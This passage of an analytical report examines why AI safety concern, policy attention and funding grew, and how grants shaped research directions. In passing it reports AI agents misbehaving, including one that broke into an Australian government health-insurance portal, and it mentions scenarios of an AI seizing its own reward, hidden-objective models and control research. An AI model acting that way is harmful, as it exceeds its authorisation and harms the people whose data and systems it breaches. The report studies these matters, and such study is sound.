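Other evidence suggests that concern about ordinary harms and concern about catastrophe can move separately. According to *Mapping AI Ethics Narratives* (2024), discussion of AI ethics on Twitter reached a record level in 2018, the year the European Union's data protection law took effect. In 2019, safety papers were still a tiny share of those at the main conferences. In the Swedish articles studied in *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), coverage of short-term risks increased much more than coverage of long-term risks after ChatGPT's release.

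### Capability, endorsement and networks

Three explanations are common: people saw what AI could do, eminent scientists endorsed the warnings, and organisations built earlier were ready to advise governments.

The visible capability of chatbots best explains the researchers' behaviour. Researchers could test, attack and try to control these systems, whereas earlier work on advanced AI had often been about systems that did not yet exist. Some researchers may have become interested in the new problems without becoming more worried.

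Advances in AI capability explain British policy less well. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, ministers wrote that it would be "premature" to regulate in response to large, general-purpose AI models. They announced the taskforce partly to give Britain its own capabilities and to spread the use of AI, though they also mentioned safety. By June, Sunak had shifted its focus to safety and chosen Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth, a technology investor, had signed the pause letter and written that people were "not powerless to slow down this race".

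The change between March and June was in who was giving the warnings, as OpenAI released nothing comparable to GPT-4 in that time. Ministers may also have needed time to react, since officials must have drafted most of the March paper before GPT-4 came out.

At a parliamentary hearing in January 2023, recorded in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the chair, Greg Clark, began by reading out three questions that ChatGPT had written for the inquiry. They closely resembled the committee's own. Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, then told MPs that AI with superhuman abilities "could kill everyone". He explained that people train AI with rewards, much as they train a dog with treats, but that a bear trained this way would probably just take the bag of treats. An AI able to seize control of its own reward might do the same, then use the world's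 energy to protect it. Cohen thought regulators could prevent this by restricting systems that make long-term plans, while leaving other valuable kinds of AI alone.

Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning, endorsed everything Cohen had said. One MP, Stephen Metcalfe, called the scenario "unrealistic". In May, Hinton and the heads of the three companies gave similar warnings, and Sunak responded to the extinction statement by saying the government was "looking very carefully at this" (Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*). The difference in response suggests that the speakers' standing mattered, although the release of GPT-4 in the meantime may also have made the argument easier to believe.

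The American evidence is less clear. The White House press secretary laughed at the idea of extinction from AI a few months before the government published a research plan calling for work on "existential risk". The Center for AI Safety mentions the plan alongside reactions to its own statement, but officials need months to write such a plan, so the statement can't have caused it. The pause letter, which came earlier, may have helped. Six months after the letter appeared, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that it had stopped no one but had made it more normal to express deep fears about AI.

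The response was fast because the networks behind it already existed. The Future of Life Institute was nine years old when it published the pause letter, eight days after GPT-4's release. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, writing for Freethink, attributes the response mostly to these networks, arguing that the effective altruism movement and the related rationality movement, which grew out of online forums about clear thinking, pushed a niche idea into the mainstream. Three wealthy donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for much of the work. Weiss-Blatt wants journalists to tell readers who funds the people issuing the warnings.

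British officials had also done some preparation. The government's 2021 AI strategy dealt mostly with the economy and ordinary harms, but a section at the end proposed future work on catastrophic risks.

Networks alone can't explain the timing. In 2018, Parliament's interest in AI was at a peak, and Oxford and Cambridge already had institutes that studied existential risk. Yet the Lords committee considered AI's real risks "far more mundane" than superintelligence, and the government set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In 2019, Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but no policy followed.

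Britain had the same institutes in 2023 as before, but by then ChatGPT and GPT-4 had been released and Hinton had given his warning. The networks probably affected the content of the government's response more than its timing. Without them, Britain might have responded to ChatGPT with another centre for data ethics. This judgement is based on one country, and chance played a part, because Sunak, who had close ties to Silicon Valley, had become prime minister only weeks before ChatGPT came out.

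### Did companies promote the fear?

Another explanation, offered by critics, is that AI companies promoted the risk of extinction because it was good for business. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that scrutinises automated decision-making. In 1953, American tobacco executives met to discuss the evidence against cigarettes and decided to ask for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies did something new by drawing attention to much larger future harms instead of casting doubt on present ones.

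According to Kayser-Bril, warnings about the end of civilisation helped the companies in two ways. They made discrimination and deepfakes look minor, and they let the companies present themselves as the only people able to control such dangerous machines. The timing was also convenient, because the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Kayser-Bril considers a secret agreement possible but unlikely, and thinks executives more probably noticed how well the message worked and kept using it.

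*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a similar charge, drawing on Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two prominent critics of the technology industry. They argue that talk of a superintelligent takeover diverts attention from the concentration of wealth and computing power in a few companies. Much of this debate takes place in the press, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that set out the sceptics' position systematically.

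The usual reply is that the worry is older than the companies. The Singularity Institute had turned to it by about 2005, before the founding of DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021). Weiss-Blatt's evidence, although meant as criticism, supports this reply. It includes a claim by Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, that the forum's ideas had heavily influenced leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Habryka has an interest in making the forum seem important, but DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg was one of its early users. So the worry seems to have spread from the advocates to the companies.

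These dates refute the claim that company executives invented the fear, but they are consistent with Kayser-Bril's argument that executives made use of it from 2023.

Kayser-Bril points out that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 observed one. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the letter calling for the pause. Elon Musk had, and he started a rival AI company the same year, so the criticism applies more to him than to them.

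If the companies hoped to escape regulation, they had mixed results. In June 2023 the European Parliament added requirements for general-purpose AI to the draft AI Act. Negotiators later added a category for models that posed "systemic risk", initially those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The leading companies made the handful of models above that threshold. Kayser-Bril replies that von der Leyen praised voluntary rules in the speech that included the extinction warning and later pushed to weaken the Act. Sunak also fits the critics' account, since he took the risks seriously but said that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

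Dates can't establish motive, because a frightened executive and a cynical one could have signed the extinction statement on the same day, and one person could be both sincere and aware of the advantages. Internal messages and lobbying records would be better evidence of motive, especially if they showed a company warning the public about extinction while opposing every law meant to prevent it. Dates also can't show whether politicians would have spent the time on discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction.

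### More capable agents and their incidents

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems increasingly worked as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person approving each step. American politicians had begun to discuss losing control of AI before the incidents of 2026. At a House hearing in June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi showed a clip from *The Matrix* and called rogue AI a nightmare that should wake up Congress (US Congress (2025)). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described the hearing as a sign that lawmakers were now taking human-level AI seriously.

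*What Washington Says About AGI* used language models to find and score the public statements of all 535 members of Congress. Only about 20 members took human-level AI seriously, and the search found nothing substantial from 151. About a third of the 20 or so mainly worried about losing a race with China or had not discussed existential risk. The scores are noisy, and members' votes may not match their statements.

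The incidents then gave politicians something more concrete than a film. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June, one of its agents broke into an Australian government portal for health insurance data, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Casar, Ramirez and colleagues wrote to the Speaker of the House asking for immediate hearings, before "such an incident leads to a much larger catastrophe".

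IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* also connects the incidents with growing interest in Congress. By early September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, with up to 20 years in prison for violators (OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026)).

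Yet the events of that autumn are as hard to separate as those of 2023. Representative Ted Lieu repeated a call for "kill switches" in AI systems the same week an Anthropic researcher resigned, and the resignation also drew enormous attention.

The incidents explain the growth in funding much less well. Funders had already roughly doubled their commitments in 2025. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving committed more than in all of 2025, but the Australian government learned of the June break-in only in September. People close to the companies may have heard about some cases earlier, but large grants usually take months to prepare, so the incidents are more likely to affect grants in 2027.

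The growing ability of AI systems fits the dates better than their failures do. Coefficient Giving admitted it had been slow to see how much technical safety research benefited from more capable systems, and its technical grants then more than tripled in 2025.

### New wealth

Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants are growing in 2026 mostly because it has more money to give, rather than because it thinks AI safety has become more important. Its total budget is growing much faster than AI safety's share of it.

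Coefficient Giving, whose budget comes mainly from a fortune made at Facebook, accounts for nearly half of the rise in the field's expected funding between 2025 and 2026. About another quarter comes from Longview Philanthropy, whose totals don't show how its donors made their money. About a fifth comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the only part that clearly comes from an AI company. Through the foundation, the commercial success of ChatGPT and its successors now helps pay for research on the dangers of such systems.

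Anthropic could become a much larger source of funding. It sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November 2026 and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day, the Associated Press reported. Each of its seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), they can do this without losing their majority vote on most company decisions, because a single special share carries that vote. This gives them less reason to hold on to their shares, which founders often do to keep control.

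The share sale came six weeks before the end of the year, so it explains almost none of the growth up to 2026. Expecting rich new donors could have had an earlier effect, because a foundation that expects them has less reason to save its own money and may hire staff early to advise them. There is no good estimate of how much this has mattered.

The pledges also cover all causes, not just AI safety. Any money the founders give to the field will be weak evidence that it has attracted new people, because two of them, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed.

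## Whether funding changed which research was done

Grants paid for new AI safety organisations and for training many of the people in them, but they probably had less influence on what most safety researchers chose to study. AI companies backed the two research directions that grew most, interpretability and training on human feedback. By 2026 most safety papers at the main conferences had no visible link to a safety funder. Donors seem to have mattered more in small directions that few companies or universities would have paid for. The evidence is weak, partly because more than half of the recorded grant money was not for any particular research direction.

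### How the mix changed

In 2014 the field spent about $950,000 on technical research and $800,000 on strategy. Nearly all the technical money went to MIRI's work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents, which had little to do with deep learning. One question was how such an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it cannot yet prove or disprove. The strategy money went mainly to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where researchers considered how advanced AI might arrive and how people could prepare for it.

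By 2016, technical research took 71% of spending and strategy 23%, according to Seb Farquhar's estimates. The technical work had also spread across different kinds of organisation, with non-profits spending $1.84 million on it, companies $1.60 million and universities $1.22 million. MIRI still had the largest single programme, with seven research fellows.

From 2019 onward, the papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS show more clearly which safety research was done. The language model that identified the safety papers also assigned each one to a research direction.

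| Direction | Safety papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Training models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) | 298 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 |
| Agent foundations | 27 |
| Control of untrustworthy models | 9 |
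| Eight others | 176 |

Adversarial robustness was the largest direction in safety research from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. The early lead is based on few papers, because the three conferences accepted only 105 safety papers in those years. Robustness was also already a large subject in ordinary machine learning, so safety donors did not have to create it.

Agent foundations, once half of the field, makes up about 1% of these papers. This count somewhat understates MIRI's work, because MIRI had decided to keep most of its results private. But in 2024 MIRI shifted from technical research to communications and policy. By then people were worried about large neural networks, which researchers could experiment on, and a theory of idealised agents was less useful to those researchers.

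Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), by contrast, disappeared from the field because it succeeded. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Researchers developed the method partly for safety, and companies then found that it made chatbots far more useful. A search of arXiv finds 25 papers on RLHF and related methods for 2021, 275 for 2023 and 1,777 for 2025. Some of this growth comes from the search terms, which include newer techniques that hardly existed in 2021. Most of the recent authors would probably describe their work as ordinary machine learning. Counting all of these papers as safety research would greatly exaggerate the field's growth, but excluding them would make one of its most successful ideas look like a failure.

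AI companies had their own mix of safety research topics. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It put 39% under better use of human feedback, 24% under interpretability, 13% under robustness and 11% under evaluations (tests of what a system can do or tends to do). None was about controlling untrustworthy models.

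Delaney and colleagues attributed much of this to three incentives: a company's reputation, regulation, and whether the research makes its products more useful. They saw little incentive for work on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study the misbehavior. But Anthropic published such a study in March 2025, in which one group gave a model a hidden objective and others tried to find it. The values of company staff, which Delaney and colleagues left out of their analysis, may explain why Anthropic did this work despite the weak incentive.

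### Whether the grants came first

A grant can explain a direction's growth only if it came before the growth. For interpretability the order is mixed. The narrow search for interpretability papers on arXiv shows the yearly number doubling to 69 in 2021, then rising to 81, 125 and 257 before reaching 657 in 2025. (The last figure matches the conference total by coincidence.)

Open Philanthropy, the field's main donor, asked for proposals on the subject in October 2021, when the number of papers was already doubling. The call, which Bergal (2021) posted as *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, covered interpretability, honest AI, human feedback, and measuring risks, and offered up to $1 million over two years. Open Philanthropy awarded $14.46 million in April 2022, according to its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, and the total later rose to $15.7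 million. It lists five professors under interpretability.

A professor who won a grant in April 2022 might hire students that autumn and publish from 2023 onwards, so the grants could have contributed to the faster growth of those years. But five research groups cannot account for most of that growth. Even if each had published ten papers in 2025, their 50 papers would be less than 8% of that year's 657.

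The call also followed work that already looked promising. Bergal and Beckstead, who ran it, said Chris Olah had written the description of the interpretability problem. Olah had published a well-known series on the "circuits" inside image classifiers in 2020 and had since helped to found Anthropic. Early results like these may have persuaded both donors and researchers, in which case papers would have followed the grants even if the grants had no effect.

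It is also hard to tell whether funding led to work on evaluations, because the work appears to have started first. The group that became METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, started in 2022 and tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. In one compilation of itemised grants, money specifically for evaluations begins only in 2024, when governments and donors could already see what such tests looked like.

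Grants to Redwood Research probably made its move into research on control possible, since the three large companies had published nothing on the subject by mid-2024. But the donors did not choose that direction in advance. Redwood received $25.4 million from Open Philanthropy between 2021 and 2023, and $6.6 million from the FTX Future Fund in July 2022. These grants supported the organisation, which had started with other problems, including training language models to avoid harmful output even under attack. Its researchers chose to work on control, and they had a formal research agenda by 2023.

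The best evidence that a grant programme started research comes from 2016. Farquhar estimates that universities spent nothing on technical AI safety in 2015 and that most of their 2016 spending came from the Future of Life Institute's grants. The grants' effect on publications is unknown because the yearly conference series begins only in 2019.

It is hardest to tell when a grant affected research if the grant paid to train someone. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* records $116,072 in September 2023 for Sam Marks's postdoctoral position. Marks later joined Anthropic and led its study of the model with the hidden objective. A count of papers by employer would credit that study to Anthropic, although Open Philanthropy had paid for part of Marks's training.

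### Papers per dollar

If money determined the mix, a direction with twice the grants should have roughly twice the papers. The comparison works as follows:

expected papers = grants to the direction × (all papers ÷ all grants)

By this calculation, interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as expected from its $1.04 million in itemised grants. This suggests that researchers took up the subject with almost no donor support.

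The $1.04 million figure is much too low, however. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research (2024)* records a single grant of $1,095,017 to the computer scientist David Bau, which is more than the supposed total for the whole direction. Adding that grant and the one for Marks's post brings the total to about $2.25 million and cuts the ratio from 37 to 17.

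NSF also gave Northeastern $9 million to build a platform on which researchers can examine the internal computations of large language models. Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024) names Bau as the project's leader. Including this grant cuts the ratio to about 3.4, but whether to include it is debatable. NSF wanted to understand how such models work and affect society, and concern about catastrophe may have played little part. The five interpretability projects of 2022 would lower the ratio further, but Open Philanthropy did not publish the amount given to each.

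Company spending makes the gap even less informative. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 19 papers on interpretability in the period that Delaney and colleagues studied, and grants did not pay for most of that work. Investors also put $50 million into Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools. Counting all funding for interpretability might eliminate the gap.

Evaluations seem to show the opposite pattern, with a large share of the funding but few papers. They received about $19 million, or 68%, of the $28 million that Open Philanthropy's database records for technical safety in 2024. Yet only 55 of the 2,328 conference papers are mainly about dangerous capabilities. Some evaluation work is probably classified under other topics, such as red-teaming, and much of the rest ends up in reports for companies or governments.

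The compilation of itemised grants is no more reliable for evaluations than for interpretability. It lists $96.7 million for evaluations but only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, so it misses most of the $19 million. About two-thirds of the total is for the Canadian and Australian institutes and the European AI Office, whose staff do much besides testing models.

General support leaves a larger gap. Of the $763.6 million in the compilation, 54% is either for fieldbuilding ($326.1 million) or has no single direction or is not for safety ($83.6 million). A fellowship programme may train fifty people who go on to study interpretability, but its grant will not be listed under interpretability.

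Research directions also differ in cost. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) estimates that a computational paper can cost less than a thousand dollars, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost up to hundreds of thousands. A donor who gave the same sum to both could get a hundred times as many computational papers without having preferred that direction.

Donors may even spend least where a subject is growing fastest. Delaney and colleagues advise them to consider what companies are likely to do anyway, to avoid funding the same work. A donor who followed this advice would give little to interpretability because Anthropic was already paying for it. Interpretability would then have many papers per grant dollar, even if every grant there had worked well. The ratio therefore shows that grants are a poor guide to where the papers are, but it cannot show whether money influenced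 researchers.

### Acknowledgements

A paper's acknowledgements usually name its funders. The researchers who linked conference papers to safety organisations and funders used these acknowledgements and authors' affiliations.

The share of safety papers with such a link fell from 56% in 2019 to 16% in 2026. With only nine papers, the 2019 figure is consistent with an underlying share anywhere from 27% to 81%, but even 27% is well above 16%. The number of papers with a link grew from 5 to 150, while the number without one grew from 4 to 804, so papers with a link account for only about 15% of the total growth.

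Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, about 5% of the total for all years. The Long-Term Future Fund appears in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8, so donors other than Open Philanthropy had very little direct part in these papers. By comparison, Google DeepMind alone has an author on 107.

This is the strongest evidence that most of the recent growth did not depend on safety grants, but it doesn't count indirect help. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of tools for studying the insides of its open models. A university researcher who uses it benefits from a lot of company spending without having a company co-author or a grant to acknowledge. A student who chose the subject after a funded reading group also benefits from funding without having a grant to acknowledge. An acknowledgment can also overstate a donor's role, because authors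 may thank a funder for a small part of the work or for a project they would have done anyway.

The published totals combine all research directions, so they show whether donors supported safety papers but not whether they changed the mix of research. Splitting the underlying data by direction could at least show where donors concentrated their money. Open Philanthropy might appear, for example, in 10% of the interpretability papers and 1% of the robustness papers. A comparison over time would be better, because it could show whether the funded papers in a direction came before the unfunded ones.

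### When the money stopped

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 looks like a natural experiment, because the exchange failed for reasons unrelated to the quality of AI safety research. If its grants had sustained the field's output, the number of safety papers should have fallen afterwards, especially in the directions it supported. Instead, the number at the three main conferences doubled in 2023 and more than tripled in 2024.

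FTX's bankruptcy is hard to use as a natural experiment on the effect of funding because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks later. Funding fell and interest surged from the same month, and researchers cannot separate the two effects using total paper counts. The Future Fund had also existed for less than a year, so some of the work it paid for would have appeared in 2023 despite the bankruptcy.

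Other donors replaced part of the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund increased its giving across all causes from $18.1 million in 2022 to $42.3 million in 2023. *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* describes a competition with $225,000 in prizes that replaced one of the Future Fund's. Small applicants still had trouble getting funding. In September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund reported a shortfall of $450,000 a month. About 600 people and groups applied to Lightspeed Grants, a new programme that could support only a small proportion of them.

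Research on American medicine suggests that an interruption in funding affects laboratories' spending on staff before it affects their papers. Tham (2020) studied laboratories whose grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lapsed while they waited for renewal. In the two years around the delay, the laboratories cut spending by more than 20% in an average month and by more than 90% at the worst point. Most of the cut was in payments to employees, and laboratories with other grants cut less. An equivalent study for FTX would check who still worked at each named recipient a year later.

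Redwood's recorded grants from the two funders fell from $17.3 million in 2022 to $5.3 million in 2023, yet it set out its work on control in 2023. Grants often cover several years, so its spending need not have fallen as much. Redwood's case shows that an organisation with a second donor can survive losing the first, and even change subject soon afterwards.

In May 2024, OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, the best-known group working on scalable oversight. This removed company support rather than grants. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, moved to Anthropic, and others also continued similar work elsewhere. Research in an area can continue after its main backer withdraws if several rich employers want to hire the same people.

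The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, after its faculty at Oxford had stopped it from hiring and raising funds for several years. Donors might well have continued to support it, so its closure suggests that a research direction can lose its institution for reasons other than a lack of money.

### How much it costs to change a scientist's subject

The best estimate of how much funding it takes to get researchers to change direction comes from American biomedicine. The NIH accepts proposals on almost any medical subject, but it also issues targeted calls, with money set aside for subjects it considers neglected. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) bases its estimate on these calls.

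Myers scored how similar each call's text was to each scientist's earlier papers by the topics they shared, giving rare topics more weight. Myers then examined which scientists applied, accounting for the money on offer and the expected competition. Persuading a scientist to move one standard deviation further from their earlier work took about four times as much expected funding. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives this as an extra $1 million a year.

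One standard deviation is a small move. In the appendix, Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a close next project, and testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be an average one. Making the second project as attractive as the first takes roughly the fourfold increase. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), similarity to past work influenced scientists' decisions far more than grant size did.

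If AI researchers were like biomedical ones, Open Philanthropy's 2021 call would have led few people to change subjects. It offered at most $1 million over two years, or $500,000 a year, which is half the extra sum in the earlier version of Myers's paper. It would mostly have attracted people already close to the subject, such as Bau, who had studied the insides of neural networks for years.

AI researchers can probably change subject more cheaply, though. A biologist may need new equipment costing over $100,000, while someone who studies language models can often examine a safety problem with the models and computers they already use. NIH officials also said they used targeted calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, which are likely to be subjects that scientists find less attractive, whereas AI safety had become fashionable by 2024. Myers's figure is therefore probably too high for AI. But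 the importance of similarity helps to explain why so many authors entered the field without safety grants, since working on chatbot safety was only a small change of subject once language research was mainly about chatbots.

Flexible support may change research more than targeted calls do. *Off the beaten path* contrasts Myers's result with earlier work by Azoulay and colleagues on the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, whose grants support people instead of particular projects. Those grants encouraged biomedical scientists to explore new lines of research. Redwood's turn to control fits that pattern, but it is one case, and nobody has compared Redwood with a similar organisation that lacked flexible support.

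Myers also found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants were more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost of targeting.

### The criticism that donors shaped the field's questions

Donors can influence things such as who gets trained in a field, which forums people read and what they consider a good argument, without determining the field's paper counts. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make this kind of criticism in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They describe overlapping groups interested in effective altruism and existential risk as one community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge.

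Ahmed and colleagues studied four ways that people come to agree on what matters: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Each supports the others. For example, a student might read *Superintelligence* in a university group, take career advice from the same community, join an AI company, and then judge research by what the community's forum discusses. Ahmed and colleagues argue that FTX's money in 2022 strengthened these groups and spread their ideas to journalists and politicians. On this account, donors mainly paid for the means of reaching agreement.

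*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their study to warn of an intellectual monoculture, in which a small group with great influence on policy relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes rules that would let outsiders check the group's claims, such as requiring researchers to share their data and disclose attempts to find faults in their own work. Such rules could expose weak results, but they would do less to identify questions that nobody in the community thinks to ask.

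Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes similar complaints, although Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder. It describes funders, researchers and company staff who live near each other, move between the same few organisations and are sometimes married to one another. It also cites researchers who compare studies of scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. They warn that in both cases a small group that expects a striking result may read too much into what it sees.

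The most specific charge concerns interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, did write the interpretability section of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. But most of the papers came years later, from people with no visible link to either organisation. Hendrycks also leads a group that favours other methods and may seek money from the same donors.

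Anthropic may still have influenced those outsiders by example. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, wrote in 2024 that academics had taken up this line of research partly for practical reasons: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The joke suggests that both student demand and money drew professors in. Anthropic's famous results could have created that demand without any grant.

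Donors' choices also show in the research the field lacks. *Studying People to Study AI* points out that OpenAI's one-off grants and UK AISI's Alignment Project mainly supported technical work on alignment, although research on how people behave with AI costs more. It adds that such methods do not spread much if the field's leading figures neither use nor value them. This is perhaps the most persuasive version of the criticism, because counting papers cannot capture research that was never started.

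Open Philanthropy, the field's main donor, also helped fund efforts to measure it. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which produced both Toner and Acharya's map of safety research and ETO's yearly counts. Both use broader definitions than the donor's focus on catastrophe, so there is no sign that the money biased them in the donor's favour. But without funding, fewer people would have tried to measure the field's size.

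### The funders' account

Berger and Oehlsen describe Open Philanthropy's early approach as a response to how little it knew. In 2020 its programme director Luke Muehlhauser could not say whether stricter regulation or faster AI development would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. The organisation therefore supported academic research, new institutions and training, gave recipients considerable freedom, and regarded disagreement among them as an advantage.

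Some of its choices support this account. It gave the top prize in its AI worldviews contest to a paper that strongly challenged its opinions at the time. It also funded two groups that reached opposing results on biological weapons. One found that language models could help untrained people develop new pathogens, and the other found no substantial increase in the risk of an attack.

These examples are evidence against the charge that the funder wanted a particular conclusion, but not against the charge that it chose the questions. Both groups studied whether AI increases the danger of biological attack, a question that matters most to people already concerned about catastrophe. Open Philanthropy says openly that it focuses on the worst risks. Any funder has to choose its questions, but the choice has more effect when it supplies over half the money.

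Some research directions may have gone unfunded simply because Open Philanthropy had too few staff. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, gave this explanation, as did Berger. In September 2023 only one of its grantmakers worked mainly on technical safety. One person can investigate only a limited number of proposals, and is likely to begin with familiar subjects and people.

Favaloro added that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they had missed, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. This counts against the idea that donors were turning away many promising alternatives. But his colleagues decided which projects were excellent, and academics who expected a refusal would not have prepared a project for them to find.

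### A study that would settle more

The effect of funding is hard to measure because funders choose people who are likely to do well. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) found that, among more than 130,000 NIH grants, projects with better review scores produced better results, even after allowing for the investigator's record. If the winners of a safety grant later publish more than the rejected applicants, the reviewers may simply have recognised the stronger applicants.

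A funder that scores its applicants could reduce this problem by comparing those just above the funding line with those just below it. They should be similar in ability and interests, so a later difference would probably come from the grant. The study would need these steps:

1. Keep the score and proposed direction of every applicant, including those refused.
2. Record what each person had published before applying.
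3. Follow both groups for about five years, whoever employs them.
4. Have someone who does not know which applicants won classify their later papers by direction.
5. Record any money the refused applicants obtained elsewhere.

The long period would include people who trained on a grant but published later, at a company. The last step matters because several donors support the same small field. If most applicants rejected by one fund received money from another, funded and rejected applicants would look alike even if funding had a large effect.

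The main obstacle is that too few applicants fall near the funding line. Suppose 20% of those just below the line go on to publish in the proposed direction, compared with 35% of those just above. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 135 people on each side. If 50% of those just above the line published, about 36 on each side would be enough. Even a fund with 600 applications has only a small proportion near its line, so several funds would have to pool their records and agree on how to score proposals.

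A lottery would be simpler. Reviewers could accept the best applications, reject the weakest and draw lots among those they cannot choose between. In *Experimentation at NIH*, Myers (2023) argues that NIH should run experiments on its own methods. A private foundation could do the same and would have fewer people to persuade.

Either study would measure the effect on borderline applicants only. It would miss professors who changed subject because they saw a call and then found other money, and it would reveal little about the strongest applicants, who might have succeeded anyway. Someone could measure the wider effect by comparing research on directions named in a call with research on similar directions left out, before and after the call was published. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical proposals is large enough to try this on, but the first papers from its grants are only now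 appearing.
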